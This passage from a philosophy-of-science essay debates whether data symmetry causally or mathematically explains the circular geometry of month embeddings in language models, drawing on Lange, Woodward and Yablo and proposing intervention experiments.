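*Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?* (Jha, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) discusses a closer parallel, which comes from Lange. Gas that starts at one point and spreads equally in all directions ends up with a bell-shaped concentration curve, and John Herschel derived such curves from symmetry. Lange calls this derivation causal because the symmetry belongs to the processes that move the gas. The months' symmetry likewise belongs to the text that shapes the vectors during training. So by Lange's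 standard, the full explanation, from text to circle, is probably causal.

### Which way the explanation runs

Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that the mathematics in Lange's examples supports the reversed arguments equally well. If a mother shared her strawberries equally among three children, she can't have had 23. That argument is valid, but the sharing doesn't explain how many strawberries she had. They reverse each of Lange's examples and conclude that something other than the mathematics, often causation, determines which fact explains the other.

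The theorem about waves has the same problem. If the months' vectors don't lie on waves, the table they encode can't have the symmetry of a ring. May's odd position is therefore evidence that its counts are unusual, but it doesn't explain the counts, which are unusual because "may" is also a verb.

Interventions show the direction of causation, which the theorem does not. An experimenter who changes the text and retrains the network can change the vectors, but when Engels and colleagues moved a month's representation to another position inside a trained model, the training text did not change.

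Craver and Povich consider a possible reply from Lange, that the knot is part of the situation we are asking about, while in the reversed example we only take the untying for granted. They can't see how to draw this distinction, because we can also ask why there is no trefoil knot in the shoelace that Terry untied, which makes the untying part of the question too.

They also show how to make a causal explanation look mathematical. For example, the length of a flagpole's shadow depends on the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines. If the question already includes all of these facts, answering it takes only trigonometry.

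Jha and colleagues make a similar complaint about honeycombs. Bees build hexagonal cells partly because using less wax gave their ancestors an advantage, which is a causal explanation. If we ask instead why bees that use as little wax as possible build hexagons, the answer is purely geometrical, but only because the question now assumes the evolutionary part. In *Defending “Distinctively Mathematical” Scientific Explanations*, Lange (2025) rejects the charges of inconsistency and of manipulating the questions.

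The claim that symmetry explains the circle is ambiguous because it could answer either of two questions. The first is why Gemma places the months on a circle, and the answer depends on Gemma's training text and how training used it. The second is why a faithful copy of a ring-symmetric table consists of waves, and the theorem that Karkada and colleagues prove is enough to answer it. Their comparisons with Gemma bear on the first question.

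### What an experiment can test

The symmetry explanation links a claim about the data, a claim about learning, and a theorem. Experiments can test the two claims, and either could turn out to be false. The experimenter uses the theorem to work out which result would count as a success.

We can see the difference in what researchers would give up after a failed test. If a network trained on ring-symmetric data showed no waves, they would keep the theorem, check the data and the measurements, and then conclude that this network doesn't encode the table in the way they assumed. The autoencoders that placed cyclic features at right angles are an example of such a network.

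When researchers calculate vectors directly from a co-occurrence table, the connection between the two is mathematical. *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* (Woodward, 2018) covers such cases because it allows explanations to use generalisations that hold for mathematical reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the Königsberg bridges as an example, since people can move the bridges but can't change which layouts allow a walk that crosses each bridge exactly once. The month embeddings that Karkada and colleagues edited are another example of this kind.

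Training a network is a calculation too, since the final weights follow by arithmetic from the text, the starting weights and the learning rule, but a computer still has to carry out that arithmetic. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that to say a physical system carries out a computation is to make a claim about its causal structure. Interventionists likewise count a computational explanation as causal if it correctly describes how the outputs would change with the inputs, though other philosophers see such explanations as closer to mathematical ones.

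These points suggest a mixed view, in which the structure of the data causes the geometry through training, and the theorem explains why this structure leads to waves rather than some other pattern. Craver and Povich hold a similar view of explanation in general, in which mechanisms produce phenomena but only within mathematical limits.

According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a good explanation of a neural network should expose the structure it has learned. By that standard, the theorem about matrices explains nothing about Gemma until someone shows that Gemma's representations contain the relevant pattern.

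A defender of the causal reading can object to giving the theorem a separate place in the explanation, since most quantitative explanations use mathematics. Explaining the electric field around a charged wire, for example, requires solving an integral, and Lange agrees that this explanation is causal. The philosopher Michael Strevens treats even the Königsberg case as causal. In his view, the mathematics only represents the structure that limits where people can walk.

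*The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation* raises the related difficulty of how a purely mathematical fact could explain a physical one, if explaining something means showing what it depends on. We can ask what the representations of the months would look like if the kernel were different, but not if the theorem were false.

Defenders of the constraint view can object that the mixed view describes one network at a time and so misses why such different systems share the same waves. They can also point out that, according to the proof, the components are waves under exact ring symmetry no matter how co-occurrence falls off with distance. Woodward considers counting information about what makes no difference to an outcome as explanatory, even though it doesn't tell us how to change that outcome.

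The causal objection seems stronger when we ask about one trained network, because the proof is then a step in calculating the effect of the data, while the constraint objection is stronger when we compare systems. The mixed view is consistent with both objections if we treat these as separate questions.

Physicists' use of symmetry raises a similar issue. *Symmetries and Explanatory Dependencies in Physics* (Saatsi and French, 2018) keeps Woodward's idea that an explanation shows what the outcome depends on, but drops the requirement that the dependence be causal. On this view, a symmetry explains an outcome by showing how the outcome would have differed if the symmetry had been different. This describes the calculated month embeddings well, and would let researchers accept symmetry as an explanation without deciding whether it is a cause.

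### Whether symmetry itself can be a cause

Even if the data cause the geometry, their symmetry may not. The symmetry is a pattern in the co-occurrence counts, or in philosophers' terms, it supervenes on them. An experimenter therefore can't change the symmetry without changing some of the counts, and those changes might account for the entire effect on the geometry.

The same worry arises in the philosophy of mind, where the exclusion argument says that mental states can't cause an effect if the underlying brain states are already sufficient for it. Michael Baumgartner used this argument against interventionism. Applied here, the problem is that an intervention on the symmetry should affect the geometry only through the symmetry, but it also changes counts that may affect the geometry directly. The experimenter would need to hold those counts fixed, which is impossible while changing the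 symmetry.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that exclusion arguments make mistaken assumptions about how to test a property that depends on others in this way. Nobody tests whether the temperature of a room matters by holding the speed of every air molecule fixed. Critics answer that if we don't hold the underlying details fixed, we can no longer use an experiment to distinguish a pattern that has an effect from one that merely accompanies the details responsible for it. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, develop what they consider the strongest version of the exclusion argument and then propose a new way to avoid its conclusion.

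The philosopher Stephen Yablo's principle of proportionality is more useful for designing an experiment. Under this principle, a cause should include the details that make a difference to the effect and leave out the rest. In Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at any shade of red.

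By this principle, symmetry is the right cause of some feature of the geometry if that feature stays the same when the counts change but the symmetry remains, and changes when the symmetry breaks. To test this, we can split the co-occurrence table into two parts:

$$M_{ij}=\bar M_{d(i,j)}+R_{ij}$$

Here $\bar M_{d(i,j)}$ is the average over all pairs as far apart as $i$ and $j$, and $R_{ij}$ is the pair's departure from that average. Twelve months form 66 pairs, so there are six averages and 60 departures that can vary independently. The table has the symmetry of a ring when every departure is zero. Within limits, an experimenter can change the averages while keeping the departures at zero, or introduce departures while keeping the averages fixed.

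The table applies this to the earlier ring of six words, where neighbouring words have a similarity of 0.5. The symmetry score is the $R^2$ that Storan and colleagues used for the months.

| Change | Averages | Symmetry score | Two largest eigenvalues | Predicted picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 1 | 1.50, 1.50 | Hexagon with steps of 60° |
| Raise second neighbours from 0 to 0.2 | Changed | 1 | 1.30, 1.30 | Smaller hexagon with steps of 60° |
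| Alternate the links between 0.6 and 0.4 | Original | 0.94 | 1.53, 1.53 | Circle with steps of 41° and 79° |
| Reorder these links as 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | Original | 0.94 | 1.62, 1.39 | Slightly stretched, uneven loop |

When the links alternate, the words move together in pairs. If $p$ is the stronger link and $q$ the weaker one, the angle $\alpha$ between two strongly linked words is given by

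$$\tan\alpha=\frac{\sqrt3\,q}{2p-q}$$

and the next step is $120^\circ-\alpha$. All six words remain the same distance from the centre, so an experimenter who only checked whether they lay on a circle would miss the change.

Alternating links also avoid the frequency problem that comes with weakening a single link. Each word has one strong link and one weak one, so all the words would still be equally common in a prompt made of pairs. In the reordered version, however, the second word, B, would make up 20% of the prompt and the last, F, 13%, compared with 17% for each of the others.

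If networks followed these predictions, symmetry would pass Yablo's test as a cause of the even spacing. The even spacing would survive a change to the averages that keeps the symmetry, and it would disappear when the symmetry breaks with the averages unchanged. But symmetry would be too specific as a cause of the loop, because the loop would survive both symmetry breaks. Symmetry also doesn't guarantee a loop, since a different kernel can split the same six words into two triangles.

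The degree of symmetry also doesn't determine the shape. The last two rows of the table have the same score and the same six link strengths, but only the alternating links keep the two leading eigenvalues equal. They do so because they keep a weaker symmetry, in which moving every word two places round the ring leaves the link strengths unchanged.

We therefore need to say which geometric feature we are attributing to symmetry. Symmetry plausibly causes the even spacing, while the averages determine which wave leads. A closed chain of similar neighbours is a more plausible cause of the loop.

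One could object that the full table of counts will always be a better explanation than its symmetry. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that interventionism favours the most detailed explanation, because that explanation lets us answer the most questions about what would have happened under other conditions. The full table does predict more than the symmetry, including the displaced position of May.

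The usual reply is that some details stop mattering once we know a more general fact. If we know that the table has exact ring symmetry, we don't need the averages to tell whether the components can be waves, though we still need them to find the size of each wave. The symmetry therefore better explains why the months' positions follow waves, even though the full table better explains where each month lies.

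### The surviving circle and the copied neighbours

The two readings lead to different conclusions about the experiment in which Karkada and colleagues set the links between months to chance level and the circle survived. Those links may still support the circle in ordinary text, alongside a backup cause that can sustain it without them. If two nails hold up a picture and either would be enough, removing one has no effect, although it was helping to support the picture. A simple interventionist verdict would be that the links don't cause the circle, because changing them made no difference to it, but this ignores backup causes.

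An interventionist would therefore first remove the backup by randomising the isolated months in a corpus. If the circle remained, changing the links between months would then show whether those links were supporting it.

On the constraint reading, the circle had to survive the edit if enough words vary with the seasons, because changing only 144 entries could not then rotate the leading seasonal patterns very far. This explains the result better than saying that the edit had no effect, because it also covers every other edit to those entries. But it still depends on how many English words vary with the seasons and how strongly, which someone has to measure in the text.

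The result also shows how a correct theorem can give a wrong prediction. The theorem predicts no circle when applied to the months' edited block alone. That prediction was wrong because the vectors didn't encode that block on its own.

For the prompt experiments, the strongest causal evidence comes from Arditi's removal of attention heads. Removing previous-token heads destroyed the grid, but removing the same number of induction heads didn't, so the previous-token heads are probably a causal step between the prompt and the geometry.

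These heads explain why the vectors mix, and the constraint reading explains mathematically why mixing produces a map, whatever the words mean. Neither explanation requires translation symmetry, since both apply to a grid, which doesn't have it. For these experiments, both readings support neighbour structure as the more general explanation, with the waves on a ring as a special case.

It is hard to see how any result of changing the data could decide between the two readings, because they differ over what explains the outcome. Lange accepts that 24 strawberries would have changed the outcome, and a defender of the constraint reading can likewise accept every prediction about what happens when the counts change.

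Experiments can still show how much the explanation depends on contingent details, such as a network's design, size and starting weights. If networks produced the same waves from ring-symmetric data whatever these details were, the learning step would begin to resemble Newton's second law in Lange's pendulum example, a general framework that holds regardless of the details. The evidence so far suggests that the details do matter, since Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders lost the circle when the middle layer grew.
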